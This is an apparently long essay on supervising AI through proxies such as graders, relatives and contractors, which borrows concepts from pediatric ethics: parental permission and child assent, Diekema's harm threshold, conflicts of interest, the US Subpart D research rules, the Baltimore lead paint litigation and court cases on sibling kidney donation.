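# Oversight of AI by proxies whose interests may diverge from the people affected

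## Permission, assent and conflicts of interest: the ideas the cases need

In proxy oversight of artificial intelligence, one person or organisation supervises an AI system that affects someone else. This is common. Paid graders score a chatbot's answers during its training on behalf of users. Parents receive alerts about what their teenagers type. Contractors use software to review patients' requests for treatment. In each case the supervisor may want something that the people affected do not, or may misjudge what those people want.

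Medicine has dealt with proxy decisions for much longer, especially in pediatrics, where someone else decides for nearly every patient. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have debated what a parent's agreement amounts to, how much a child's refusal counts and when outsiders may step in. No established literature applies their answers to AI oversight as a whole, so the comparison has to be justified by argument.

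Suppose a woman installs an AI voice assistant in her elderly father's kitchen. It reminds him to take his pills, listens for falls and sends her a summary each evening. The daughter is the *proxy*, who chooses the settings and reads the summaries in his place. The father is the *affected party*, who bears the consequences. She might leave the microphone on all day because she believes he is afraid of falling, when he actually fears losing his privacy. That would be a *misjudgment*, an honest error about what he wants or needs. Or she might know that he hates it and leave it on because it saves her a drive across town. The two cases look the same to him because the microphone is on either way.

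### From proxy consent to permission and assent

Informed consent requires a doctor to explain the illness and the options, check that the patient understands and is able to decide, and leave the patient free to say no. Young children cannot give this kind of consent, so doctors treated the parents' agreement as the child's consent, given "by proxy". This worked reasonably well because most parents look after their children's interests.

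The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995), which the physician William Bartholome had first drafted ten years earlier, criticizes the term "proxy consent". Consenting means expressing something for oneself, based on one's own beliefs, values and goals, so nobody can do it for another person. The term also obscured the pediatrician's duty to give the child competent care based on what the child needs, whatever the parent wishes. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) likewise says that in research, parents can give informed consent only for themselves.

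The Academy put two ideas in place of proxy consent. *Permission* is a proxy's agreement on another's behalf. It requires the same information, understanding and freedom from pressure as informed consent, but it does not settle the matter in the way an adult's own consent would. *Assent* is the affirmative agreement of someone who lacks the authority to give binding consent. Silence does not count, a point that US regulators wrote into their rules on child research. The Academy listed four elements of assent:

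1. helping the patient towards an awareness of the condition that suits their stage of development;
2. telling the patient what to expect from tests and treatment;
3. assessing what the patient understands and what is shaping the response, including any improper pressure to accept;
4. asking whether the patient is willing to accept the proposed care.

The last of these has two conditions. Nobody should ask for a child's view without meaning to weigh it seriously. If treatment will go ahead whatever the child says, the child should be told so plainly and not be given a pretence of choice. The Academy also warned against "assent forms", saying that paperwork could never replace the conversation.

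How much each party's agreement counts depends on the child's age. For a baby's vaccinations, parental permission is enough. For a blood test at nine or a back brace at 11, the doctor should also seek the child's assent. For many decisions in the middle teens, the Academy preferred the patient's own informed consent, citing evidence, which it acknowledged was limited, that adolescents of 14 and over may decide about as well as adults. The Academy's later technical report, *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), kept this scheme and described permission and assent as an active process in which the child's opinion counts for more as the child matures.

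*Dissent* is an expressed refusal or objection, whether or not it binds anyone. In the 1995 statement, the American Academy of Pediatrics held that a child's persistent dissent may be ethically binding, most clearly in research that cannot benefit the child. Dissent should also carry considerable weight when a treatment is inessential or can safely wait. A child who wants time to get over a fear should have it. Necessary treatment may sometimes proceed over an objection, though parents and doctors who overrule a child risk damaging the child's relationship with them. The weight of a refusal therefore depends largely on what would be lost by honouring it. By that test, the father's objection to the kitchen microphone would be hard to dismiss even if he were nine years old.

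### Standards for judging a proxy

Under the traditional rule, the *best interests standard*, a proxy should choose what is best for the affected party. The main alternative for adults is *substituted judgment*, under which the proxy should choose what the affected party would have chosen. Substituted judgment suits people who have expressed their views in the past, although relatives often guess those views wrongly. It is of little use for a small child, who has never had settled views about medical care.

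Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, took up the narrower question of when the state may overrule a parent who refuses treatment. Courts and doctors usually answered by appealing to the child's best interests. Diekema thought this was a mistake, because both sides can claim to be serving those interests. Jehovah's Witness parents who refuse a blood transfusion may believe that their child's salvation is at stake. A parent in a well-vaccinated town can argue rationally that skipping the measles vaccine spares the child a small risk. Besides, nobody holds parents to this standard in ordinary life. Diekema's example is a parent who drives to Starbucks with the children in the car, exposing them to measurable danger just to get coffee.

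His alternative is a *harm threshold*. Outsiders may override a parent only when the decision significantly raises the likelihood of serious harm, compared with the other options. Even then he set further conditions, eight in all:

- the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm;
- the harm is imminent;
- the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it;
- the treatment is of proven efficacy;
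- the treatment does not itself carry a comparable risk, and its balance of benefit over burden is clearly better than that of the parents' choice;
- no less intrusive option would prevent the harm;
- the state would act the same way in all similar cases;
- most parents would find the intervention reasonable.

The case of Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with an aggressive lymphoma, shows how much the fifth condition matters. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that offered him a less than 40% chance of survival. By Diekema's estimate, the refusal raised his risk of death from 60% to 100%, and the harm was imminent. The Delaware Supreme Court still sided with the parents, because the treatment was toxic and dangerous and would probably fail.

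"Significant" and "serious" may be just as subjective as "best". Diekema accepted that someone always has to interpret the words, but argued that people would at least be arguing about the right thing. This seems right, within limits, because a harm threshold changes what a hospital has to show before it can go to court, even if the two sides then disagree about whether the hospital has shown it. The view has since gained support. Navin and Wasserman, in *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment*, read the Academy's 2016 documents as allowing pediatricians to override parents only past such a threshold. They wanted parental permission to have a still larger role, partly because involved parents bring out relevant facts and resist poor default practices.

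The philosopher and pediatrician Lainie Friedman Ross proposed another model, *constrained parental autonomy*. It lets parents trade one child's best interests against the family's interests, as long as every child's basic needs are secure and nobody suffers abuse, neglect or exploitation. Metapsychology's *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision Making*, a review of Ross's book, connects this limit to Kant's principle that one must never use another person merely as a means.

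These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same decision, as an invented case shows. A surgeon recommends repairing a 12-year-old boy's malformed ear. The operation is safe and would, on balance, make his life better, but the boy has never minded the ear and would rather skip surgery. His parents decline because the hospital visits would take them away from his seriously ill sister. They have chosen wrongly under the best interests standard but rightly under substituted judgment, since he would have declined too. Under the harm threshold, nobody may override their choice, even if it is a poor one. Under Ross's model, the choice is legitimate because the boy's basic needs are secure and a family may put the sicker child first.

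The parents might instead decline because the boy's ear attracts viewers to the family's video channel, which pays the mortgage. Diekema's verdict would stay the same, because he held that only the likely outcome matters, not the parents' motive. Ross's would probably reverse, because the parents would now seem to be exploiting their son.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate two uses of a standard, guiding the person who decides and determining when outsiders should intervene. *Constrained Parental Autonomy and the Interests of Children in Non-Intimate Families* describes how Ross questioned whether best interests can serve both purposes. A parent can aim for what is best while the hospital intervenes only to prevent serious harm. The same article doubts that Ross's model extends to children in families without close ties, and that doubt matters a good deal for AI. Diekema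 argues for giving parents latitude because they usually love and know the child, they have a whole household to balance, they may pass on their own values, and families need some room to flourish. Little of this is true of a contractor reviewing a stranger's claim. Such a proxy has no obvious right to a parent's latitude, and a harm threshold would allow it too much.

Parents also request interventions that doctors do not recommend, and in March 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) published two reports on such requests for critically ill children. Ideally, parents and doctors reach agreement through shared decision-making. When they cannot, the clinician's primary obligation is to the child's best interests, according to *Pediatric Bioethics*, a summary of the reports by the hospital Children's Mercy. Parental authority deserves respect but has limits. The reports use the phrase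 "potentially nonbeneficial" because prognosis is uncertain and mixed with value judgments, and the academy asks clinicians to watch for their own bias. Doctors may withhold treatment that is physiologically futile, according to HealthDay's *AAP guidelines address parental requests for nonbeneficial treatments* (2026). For other disputed treatments, each hospital should have a formal process that offers further information, second opinions or transfer, an ethics committee, interim measures and an appeal.

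Parents therefore get the benefit of the doubt when they refuse treatment for a child, up to the point of serious harm, but rather less when they demand it. This makes sense because granting a demand means doing something to the child. Many AI proxies are also making demands. The daughter, for example, is having her father monitored, not declining a service for him.

### Conflicts of interest, and how they differ from mistakes

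The standard definition of a conflict of interest in medicine comes from Dennis Thompson (1993). *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes it as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare.

A conflict of interest describes a person's position and does not prove misconduct. A judge trying her own brother has one however fair she is. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson, says the conflict exists whether or not anyone is swayed. Professionals often take offence at this and ask to be judged by their motives or their record instead. But outsiders can seldom read motives reliably, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Judging the decisions is not much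 easier, because the people affected often lack the knowledge to do it and experts may find the fault only after the damage is done.

Most secondary interests are legitimate, including career advancement and loyalty to friends. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure. Another person's welfare can also be a secondary interest. The parents of the boy with the malformed ear have real duties to his sister as well, and the National Academies would probably call this a conflict of obligation, a clash between two primary interests. In decisions about the boy, though, his sister's welfare is a secondary interest that could sway the judgment his parents owe him.

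Some notation, which does not come from the medical literature, helps to keep mistakes and stakes apart. For each option, let B be the true benefit to the affected party, E the proxy's estimate of that benefit, S the proxy's own stake, and w the weight the proxy gives to that stake. The proxy picks the option with the highest value of

E + w × S

In the kitchen example, the father's benefit (B), in arbitrary units, is 10 if the microphone is switched off and 6 if it is left on. The daughter's benefit (S) is 0 if it is off and 8 if it is on, because leaving it on saves her a good deal of driving.

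| Situation | Score for "off" | Score for "on" | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, w = 0 | 10 | 6 | Off |
| Misjudgment alone: she rates "off" at 5, w = 0 | 5 | 6 | On |
| Stake alone: accurate estimates, w = 0.75 | 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 | On |
| A little of each: she rates "off" at 8, w = 0.3 | 8 | 6 + 2.4 = 8.4 | On |

Either fault can produce the wrong choice on its own. With accurate estimates, any weight above 0.5 is enough to produce it. In the bottom row, the wrong choice required both faults, which makes blame hard to assign.

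It is not possible to tell from her choice which fault produced it, but the remedies differ. If she has misjudged what her father wants, a frank conversation with him should change her mind. If her stake is driving the decision, she already knows what he would say, and the stake itself has to be removed, perhaps by paying a neighbour to look in. Trying the remedies one at a time can also show which fault it was. Thompson's point applies here too. A conflict of interest exists whenever S favours one option over another, even if the weight w is zero. Outsiders can often see that S favours an option, but they cannot see w.

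This separation is less clear in practice. According to the National Academies, research suggests that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people can be influenced without being aware of it. In the notation, the stake then distorts E as well. For example, a daughter who would rather not drive may sincerely come to believe that her father likes the company.

### What assent is for

Pediatric ethicists broadly agree that doctors should involve children in decisions about their care, but they disagree about why. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a review of 29 articles on assent to treatment, found wide agreement that assent has moral value, but substantial ambiguity about what it means, how it should work and what justifies it. The justification matters because it determines what should happen when the child says no.

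Sibley, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *Developing a new justification for assent*, considered research on children and rejected three common justifications for seeking a child's assent. The first is a right to decide, which presupposes competence, and children who can only assent are by definition not competent to consent. The second is the child's best interests, but adults overrule children on that same ground. The third is respect for the child's developing autonomy. They argued that if a parent can override the child's decision, nobody is respecting it, even partially. They instead justified asking because it helps parents teach the child how to make decisions and treats the child as someone who matters morally. On this account, asking is valuable even if the child's answer does not determine what happens.

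Others see assent as a way to protect the child, so the child's answer matters a great deal. Birchley notes in *Anything Goes?* that writers on child research often treat dissent as a veto, whereas in treatment the same objection may be overridden if honouring it would cause harm. He also cites one small study in which clinicians seemed to seek assent to treatment to win the child's cooperation and avoid litigation. A doctor who mainly wants a calm patient will choose calming facts, which may not be the ones the child needs.

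Birchley counts at least five claims for assent: that it benefits under-researched groups, supports autonomy, educates, protects welfare and reduces harm. These claims can conflict. Some ethicists would accept a child's assent in order to make especially valuable studies possible, which helps children as a group by giving the child in the study less protection. Agreement can also be hard to interpret, since people with dementia sometimes agree in order to hide that they have not understood. He concludes that assent lacks the firm theoretical foundations needed to use it consistently.

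The criticism is fair, but it matters less when the affected person is an adult. The father doesn't need to be taught how to make decisions, and his cooperation is a convenience for his daughter, so the remaining reasons to seek his assent are respect and protection. His answer also has a more modest use as evidence. When he tells her he hates the device, she learns that her estimate of his wishes was wrong. If she then leaves it running, an onlooker has some reason to suspect that her own interests are influencing her. This isn't proof, because she may sincerely believe that he underestimates the danger of a fall.

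### Adults are not children

Most people affected by AI systems are competent adults, and applying rules written for children to them looks like the paternalism that medicine has spent decades trying to get rid of. The concern is partly about dignity, but also that a company that thinks of its users as wards may feel entitled to decide for them, and may ask only for their assent when it should seek their consent. Birchley describes a similar suspicion in pediatric research, where assent can look like a concession to drug companies because it is easier to obtain than consent.

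The objection is right about the standing of adults, but proxies decide for competent adults anyway. The father was competent, yet his daughter chose the settings, and a chatbot's competent users take no part in the grading. As in pediatrics, the proxy should explain what is going on, ask for the person's view only if it will count, admit when it will change nothing, and accept that outsiders may step in. These duties apply because someone else holds the power to decide, whether or not the affected party is childlike.

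A competent adult's refusal also carries more weight than a child's. The American Academy of Pediatrics acknowledged in 1995 that respect for competent patients ordinarily extends even to their refusal of life-sustaining treatment, whereas doctors may override a child who refuses necessary care. An adult's dissent therefore deserves at least as much weight as a child's, and when the decision concerns that adult alone, the refusal should normally settle it, so the father may have the microphone off even though he might fall.

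The comparison is weakest where one decision affects many people. A pediatrician treats one child at a time, but a grader's scores help shape a model for millions of users who disagree with each other, so no single refusal can settle how the model should behave. A public agency may also have good reasons to check people who do not want to be checked. In such cases dissent cannot work as a simple veto, but it can still count if people can opt out or if someone takes their objection to the decision-makers. That person could be an *independent advocate*, who speaks only for the affected party and has no tie to the proxy or to anyone who gains from the decision.

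## Research on children: the US rules and the Baltimore lead paint study

From 1956 until the early 1970s, the pediatrician Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately infected children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook State School, a crowded institution in New York for children with intellectual disabilities. The parents had signed consent forms. But in 1964 Willowbrook stopped ordinary admissions for lack of room while the research unit kept taking children, so some families had to agree to the infection to get a place. Krugman argued that most children in the wards caught hepatitis anyway, and that his unit was cleaner and better staffed. Willowbrook and other scandals led Congress to create a national commission in 1974. The commission reported on research with children in 1977, and the federal government issued rules in 1983.

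### The federal rules

The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), usually called Subpart D. They apply to research that the US Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. Before a study starts, an institutional review board (a committee that usually belongs to the institution doing the research) has to place it in one of four categories.

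| Section | What it covers | What else must be true | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| §46.404 | Minimal risk | Nothing further | One parent can be enough |
| §46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| §46.406 | More than minimal risk, with no prospect of direct benefit | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal, the experience is similar to what the child's condition already involves, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about that condition | Both parents |
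| §46.407 | Research that fits none of the other sections but could help with a serious problem affecting children | The Secretary of Health and Human Services approves it, after consulting experts and inviting public comment | Both parents |

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in a routine examination. *Research not involving greater than minimal risk*, the section on it in the current Code of Federal Regulations, had the same wording in October 2026. Where the table requires permission from both parents, one parent's is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child.

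All four categories also require adequate arrangements for seeking the child's assent. The board decides, for the whole group or child by child, whether the children are capable of assenting, based on their age, maturity and psychological state. It can waive assent when the children are too young or too ill to consult, when the study offers an important health benefit they cannot get elsewhere, or when the general research rules would let it waive an adult's consent. The exception for important benefits follows the same reasoning as the pediatricians' view that necessary treatment may sometimes go ahead over a child's objection.

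Under §46.408(c), a board may also waive parental permission when requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the children. The rule's example is neglected or abused children. The researchers must then put another suitable protection in place, and the waiver must not conflict with other laws. In a study of teenagers who have fled violent homes, for instance, a nurse from outside the research team might take the parents' role. The board decides for a kind of study or a group of children, so it does not have to judge any particular parent.

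Wards of the state have no parent to protect them, and an agency responsible for hundreds of children may not know any of them well. Wards can join research under §46.406 or §46.407 only if it concerns their situation as wards or takes place in a setting, such as a school or hospital, where most participants are not wards. Each ward must also have an advocate in addition to the guardian. Under §46.409, the advocate must have suitable experience and agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child is in the study. The advocate may sit on the review board but must have no other connection with the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation.

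To see how this works, suppose a hospital proposes a study of type 1 diabetes in children aged 5 to 15. The researchers want to do four things, and the board considers each procedure separately:

1. They will give the children a questionnaire and a finger-prick test. This is minimal risk, and one parent's permission is enough.
2. They will try out a new insulin. This is riskier but may help the children, so the board can approve it with one parent's permission if the new insulin looks at least as good a bet as the usual one.
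3. They will keep the children in hospital overnight on a drip and take repeated blood samples. The children gain nothing from this. The board might call it a minor increase over minimal risk, and children with diabetes are used to needles, so the study can go ahead if both parents agree.
4. They will do the same overnight test on healthy classmates, for comparison. The classmates have no condition for the study to investigate, so §46.406 does not cover them. The hospital must either drop this part or ask for national review.

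A nine-year-old who understands the overnight test and refuses it cannot be enrolled, even if both her parents want her to take part. She can also refuse the new insulin, because ordinary insulin is available outside the study. If she were dying and the trial offered the only promising drug, the board could accept her parents' permission alone. A boy in state care could join the overnight test, since most of the other participants live with their families, but he would need an advocate. The parents of a healthy classmate cannot sign their child up for the drip, even if they fully understand it.

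### The lead paint study

Lead damages young children's brains, and Baltimore had a lot of it in the early 1990s. Many patients of the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a pediatric hospital and research centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, lived in the city's poor neighbourhoods. *The Kennedy Krieger Case* (Schwartz, 2002) reports that 95% of the housing in those neighbourhoods contained lead paint. Removing all the paint could cost more than a house was worth, and some landlords abandoned their properties. The institute wanted to find out whether cheaper repairs would work well enough, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it a $200,000 contract.

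The fullest public account of what followed is the Maryland Court of Appeals' *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001). The design had five groups of 25 houses each:

- **Group 1** received up to $1,650 of repairs, mostly scraping, repainting and cleaning.
- **Group 2** received up to $3,500, which also paid for smoother floors and for work on windows and doors to reduce friction.
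- **Group 3** received up to about $7,000, which added new windows.
- **Group 4** consisted of older houses that had supposedly had all their lead paint dealt with already.
- **Group 5** consisted of houses built after 1980, which were presumably free of lead paint.

According to Hoffmann and Rothenberg's *Whose Duty is it Anyway?* (2002), 108 properties actually took part. The researchers randomly assigned the three levels of repair. Over two years, they measured lead in the dust of each house and in the blood of the children living there, and compared the two.

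The researchers therefore looked for families with a child between five months and four years old and turned away those who planned to move. They encouraged landlords to rent to families with young children, and in at least one of the two cases that reached the court, they required it. In return, they helped landlords apply for public grants or loans to pay for the repairs.

In the consent form, the researchers told parents that lead poisoning was a problem in Baltimore and that the repairs were not expected to remove all exposure. They promised to give parents their children's blood results and to discuss the house results and steps they could take to reduce any risk. According to the court, the form did not clearly explain that the children might accumulate lead during the study, or that the researchers were testing their blood partly to measure whether the repairs had worked. Families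 received $5 at the start and $15 for each full questionnaire, along with food coupons and small gifts.

The institute gained a contract and publishable data. Landlords got help with their repair bills and the prospect of a cheaper repair standard. Future children stood to gain the most if the cheaper repairs worked. The children in the study got free blood tests and often a better-maintained house, but they bore the risk that the repairs would fail.

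Two mothers sued. One of them, Viola Hughes, had signed the form in March 1993 for her ten-month-old daughter, Ericka Grimes. Dust samples from the day before had "hot spots", with more lead than a fully renovated house might have, but the institute did not tell Hughes about them until nine months later. In the meantime, Ericka's blood lead had risen from the normal range, which at the time went up to 9 micrograms per decilitre, to 32, which counted as highly elevated. Hughes heard about that blood result within two weeks, before she knew about the dust.

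Catina Higgins moved with her four-year-old son, Myron, into a house that had just received the middle level of repairs. That May, the institute sampled the dust with an experimental vacuum collector, which picked up high levels of lead, and with ordinary wipes, which did not. The letter to Higgins gave only the wipe results. Myron's blood lead was 17.5 in June and 21 in July before it fell in the autumn. Nobody had tested him before he moved in, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lead came from the house.

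### The ruling and the argument over it

The trial courts had dismissed both cases, ruling that the institute owed the children no legal duty. In August 2001 the Maryland Court of Appeals reversed these rulings and sent the cases back for trial. It held that researchers normally have a special relationship with the people they study, which can create a duty to warn them of danger. The court did not decide whether the institute had been negligent, and it noted little suggestion of permanent injury to either child.

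The court then went much further, holding that in Maryland a parent cannot consent to a child's taking part in nontherapeutic research, meaning research not designed to treat the participants, if there is "any risk of injury or damage to the health of the subject". Even a fuller consent form, therefore, could not have made this experiment acceptable. The judges agreed with a 1996 New York decision that had reached a similar conclusion. They also cited an old US Supreme Court statement that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves but not of their children.

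This alarmed researchers, because almost every study carries some risk. The institute warned that hundreds of projects in the state would have to stop. In October 2001 the court refused to reconsider but explained that "any risk" meant only risks that someone could spell out, beyond the small risk in everything people do, as Hoffmann and Rothenberg report. This brought Maryland closer to the federal rules, but §46.406 allows a minor increase over minimal risk and the court did not, so the overnight drip for diabetic children could pass the federal test and still fail Maryland's.

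Schwartz, a lawyer in the state attorney general's office, considered the passage on parental consent dictum, a comment that goes beyond what a court needs to decide the case. He welcomed the ruling on the researchers' duty. In 2017 a divided Maryland appeals panel extended that duty, finding that the institute also owed a duty of care to a sibling of a girl in the study, according to Lexis Legal News' *Researchers had duty of care in lead abatement study* (2017).

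The institute argued in its defence that it had made bad houses better. State law at the time did not require landlords to remove lead paint, and earlier work had shown that each of the repair methods reduced lead dust. On this view, the lead was already there, and the study added only the very small risk of taking blood and collecting dust. Lainie Friedman Ross, who proposed constrained parental autonomy, also defended the study, and Schwartz quotes her view that all the children in repaired homes could have benefited. The results seem to support her. A commentator cited by Hoffmann and Rothenberg wrote that blood lead fell in nearly all the children. The institute more cautiously reported that levels stayed constant or fell in most children and rose in a few.

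The court replied that the researchers were counting on some repairs to work less well than others, because they wanted to measure the difference. When the institute's lawyer said the homes were safe, a judge asked why anyone needed to test the children's blood. The court also pointed out that the institute had a reason to keep quiet about bad results, because a worried family might leave and the study would lose its data. The institute denied holding anything back for that reason. It argued that no standard yet defined a dust hazard, and it apparently blamed EPA testing requirements for the delays.

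Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the study with. Even the $1,650 repairs look like a benefit compared with leaving the same house unrepaired, and on that basis the study might have qualified under §46.405. But a house with those repairs looks like a hazard compared with a lead-free one, and on that basis no parent could have approved the study. The better comparison is with where each child would otherwise have lived, and the answer differs from child to child. A family already living in a house that then got repairs was probably better off. Myron moved into his house after the repairs, and nobody knows where he would have lived instead. Ericka's house had supposedly been cleared of lead hazards in 1990, although her lawyers disputed this. If it had been, the study gave her no repairs, so the argument about better housing does not apply to her.

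The delay in telling Hughes is harder to defend, since she needed to know about the dust whichever comparison is right. The court was less justified in likening the study to the experiments at Buchenwald and to the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Schwartz called these analogies inflammatory and unjust. The court itself had little doubt that those involved had mostly proper motives.

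### When parents and children disagree

The law in this case was about parents and researchers, and the children were too young to be asked. With older children, a parent may agree to a study that the child does not want. Cheah and Parker (2014), in *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings*, complain that guidelines leave unclear whose decision should prevail. They argue that a parent is not really consenting if the child's dissent can defeat that consent, and that a child's assent has no power if a parent can refuse on behalf of a willing child.

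The difficulty mostly goes away if we require both agreements, as Subpart D ordinarily does. The study cannot go ahead without the parent's permission, but that permission was never meant to be enough on its own.

Many people in Malawi took much the same view when Mangochi, Gooding and colleagues interviewed 11 children and 11 parents or guardians and held ten focus groups with about 100 other people (*How should assent to research be sought in low income settings?*, 2019). They thought that a refusal by either the parent or the child should keep the child out. Participants reasoned that overriding a parent could cause trouble at home, and that the parent would have to cope if a trial drug made the child ill. Overriding a child, they thought, would violate the child's rights. Some participants would let a willing child join against a parent's wishes, especially if the child had more schooling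 and understood the study better. Some parents thought that a reluctant child who had not understood should hear more about the benefits until the child agreed. Participants were giving opinions about disagreement in general, not describing actual disputes.

Norbäck, Höglund and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical concerns when recruiting children with cancer for research*, interviewed seven physicians and ten nurses in Sweden. Most had seen parents disagree about enrolment, either with each other or with the child, and more often in early drug trials. Sometimes the parents wanted to try another experimental treatment when the child had had enough. In other cases they hoped to help other families, though their own child could expect only side effects. The staff thought it better not to enrol a child in these cases. Some also worried about their own reputation for recruiting, and one physician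 admitted that "we can make parents agree to almost anything".

*Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research* (Norberg Wieslander, Frygner-Holm and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 11 Swedish children with cancer, 17 siblings and nine parents. Most of the families were glad to take part in research, but some children described how their parents had influenced the decision. One 12-year-old sister agreed because she knew it mattered to her mother, who would have been upset by a refusal. A 13-year-old said that her parents had already decided. An 11-year-old brother told his parents that he really did not want to take part. They accepted this, but the next day they asked whether he was sure, and he said he could try.

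Swedish law forbids research on a child under 15 who understands what it involves and objects. The brother's first answer was arguably such an objection, but he had agreed by the time the researchers met him. Taking part may not have harmed him, since 26 of the 28 children came from a study of a family-support programme, not drug trials. The interviews do not show how common such changes of mind are, because the sample was small and included only families who had taken part, which left out any child who kept refusing.

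Even so, these interviews weaken the case for relying on dissent as a warning sign. Children who love and depend on their parents may never voice an objection, or may drop it before any outsider hears it. Some parents also said that children who had been too ill or upset to discuss research at diagnosis never got another chance once they had recovered enough to talk. Researchers could help by speaking to older children alone, as the Swedish staff recommended, and by asking again later. These steps would still not protect babies or children determined to please their parents.

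### Limits on every proxy

Subpart D protects children even if no one speaks up. The board decides what parents may authorise before it knows who they are, and the same limit applies to all of them. Neither a devoted mother with a medical degree nor a father who wants the money can enrol a healthy son in the overnight drip study. The Maryland court reasoned similarly, accepting that people's motives were mostly good but still holding that no parent could have agreed to the study.

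In the notation of the kitchen example, outsiders cannot see w, the weight a proxy gives to their own stake, or tell how far that stake has distorted E, the proxy's estimate of the benefit. A fixed limit rules out the worst options before the proxy considers them, so it works without anyone measuring w or the distortion in E. For example, a rule against microphones in bathrooms would protect the father whether his daughter was selfish or sincerely mistaken. The rule would not cover the microphone in the kitchen, so the daughter would still have to decide about that one, and the father would still need a say in the decision.

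Parents have far less latitude in research than in treatment. Under Diekema's harm threshold, they may refuse treatment up to the point of serious harm. When a study offers the child no benefit, they may accept only a minor increase over minimal risk. The difference seems justified, because parents are given latitude to do well by their own child, and this kind of research benefits others. By the same reasoning, any proxy who exposes one person to risk for the sake of others should have less latitude than a parent choosing between treatments.

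Fixed limits also stop parents who would accept a modest risk to their child for good reasons, even when an older child agrees, and useful research may not happen as a result. Hoffmann and Rothenberg feared that the Maryland decision would paralyse public health studies and leave poor families with less evidence about the dangers in their own homes. The national review in §46.407 reduces this problem by allowing an important study to go ahead after experts and the public have examined it, but the Maryland holding had no such exception.

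A limit also depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. In 1992 the Johns Hopkins review board wrote to the researchers about the children in modern houses, who would have their blood tested but whose homes would get no repairs. Federal guidelines were strict about using children as controls in research that didn't benefit them, so the board suggested saying that these children would benefit by learning whether safe housing was enough to keep their lead levels down. The Maryland Court of Appeals said the board was helping researchers get around the rules. The rewording may have been unnecessary, since a few blood tests over two years arguably pose only minimal risk, and research at that level of risk doesn't have to benefit the children.

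Subpart D may not have applied to this study. Schwartz points out that the EPA had no equivalent rule, though the institute may have promised to follow the federal health department's rules in all its research. The weakness would be the same either way, because a committee from the researchers' own university decided whether the study exceeded the risk limit above which parents could not approve it. The court described such boards as primarily "in-house organs" and doubted that they were objective enough. If the court is right, a ward's advocate should not be allowed to sit on the board, and someone outside the institution should check how the board classifies the risk.

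## Children who donate bone marrow or a kidney to a brother or sister

The federal research rules let a parent accept very little risk to a child for someone else's benefit, but they do not cover ordinary treatment. When a child with leukemia needs a bone marrow transplant, the parents can let doctors anaesthetise a healthy brother or sister, who has no medical need for the procedure, and draw marrow from the hip bones with needles. Doctors look first at siblings because their tissue types are the most likely to match. Marrow holds the stem cells that make blood. About 2,000 children a year in the United States receive stem cells from another person, according to *Donor Selection for Allogenic Hemopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, a 2017 review. In roughly a third of these transplants, the donor is also a child.

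These parents are about as good as proxies get. They usually love both children and live with them, and a medical team explains the risks. But they are deciding for one child while another may be dying, and when they decide for the healthy child, the sick child's survival is a secondary interest. Many feel the strain. One mother in *Parents' experiences of living with a child with cancer*, a 2024 interview study, was happy that her other child could donate but afraid that this child would then have problems too. Some parents wished they could be the donor instead.

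### Three court decisions

Tommy Strunk, a 28-year-old railway employee from Kentucky, was dying of kidney disease. His brother Jerry, 27, lived in a state institution and had a mental age of about six, so he could not consent to donating a kidney. Doctors tested the whole family, and only Jerry was a suitable living donor. The brothers' mother asked the courts to let surgeons take one of Jerry's kidneys.

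In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), Kentucky's highest court voted four to three to allow the transplant of Jerry's kidney to his brother Tommy. Judge Osborne traced the court's power to substituted judgment, a doctrine English judges had developed for the property of people who had lost their reason. In one case the Lord Chancellor granted a pension to an earl's old servant because the earl would have approved. Nobody knew what Jerry would have approved, and the ruling in fact rested on his best interests. The lower courts had found that losing Tommy would harm Jerry more than losing a kidney, because Tommy was his role model and his tie to the family, and Jerry would have no one else close to him after their parents died. Osborne cited an estimate that the added risk to a donor was about the same as driving 16 miles every working day.

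Jerry's guardian ad litem, who represented him only in this case, questioned throughout whether the state had the power to authorise the operation. Judge Steinfeld, dissenting, wanted conclusive proof that donating would significantly benefit Jerry. He noted that a kidney from a dead donor was possible, though less likely to work. He also thought it common knowledge that a six-year-old is not greatly affected by the death of a close relative. That claim was at least as speculative as the psychiatric evidence he was criticising.

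*Hart v. Brown* (Connecticut, 1972) concerned seven-year-old identical twins. Katheleen Hart had lost both kidneys to disease, and her parents wanted her sister Margaret to give her one. Each parent had offered a kidney first. But a parent's kidney had only a 50–55% chance of lasting five years, and would have required drugs that could stunt Katheleen's growth and damage her bones. All 12 transplants between identical twins since 1966 had succeeded. The surgeons still refused to operate until a court confirmed that the parents could give permission.

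The judge confirmed the parents' decision, finding that the operation would be "most beneficial" to Katheleen and "of some benefit" to Margaret, who, as far as she could understand the question, wanted her sister back. A psychiatrist testified that Margaret would be better off in a happy family, but the judge gave this limited weight because the girls were so young. He relied more on the fact that others had examined the parents' reasoning, including the doctors, a clergyman and a lawyer who acted for Margaret alone.

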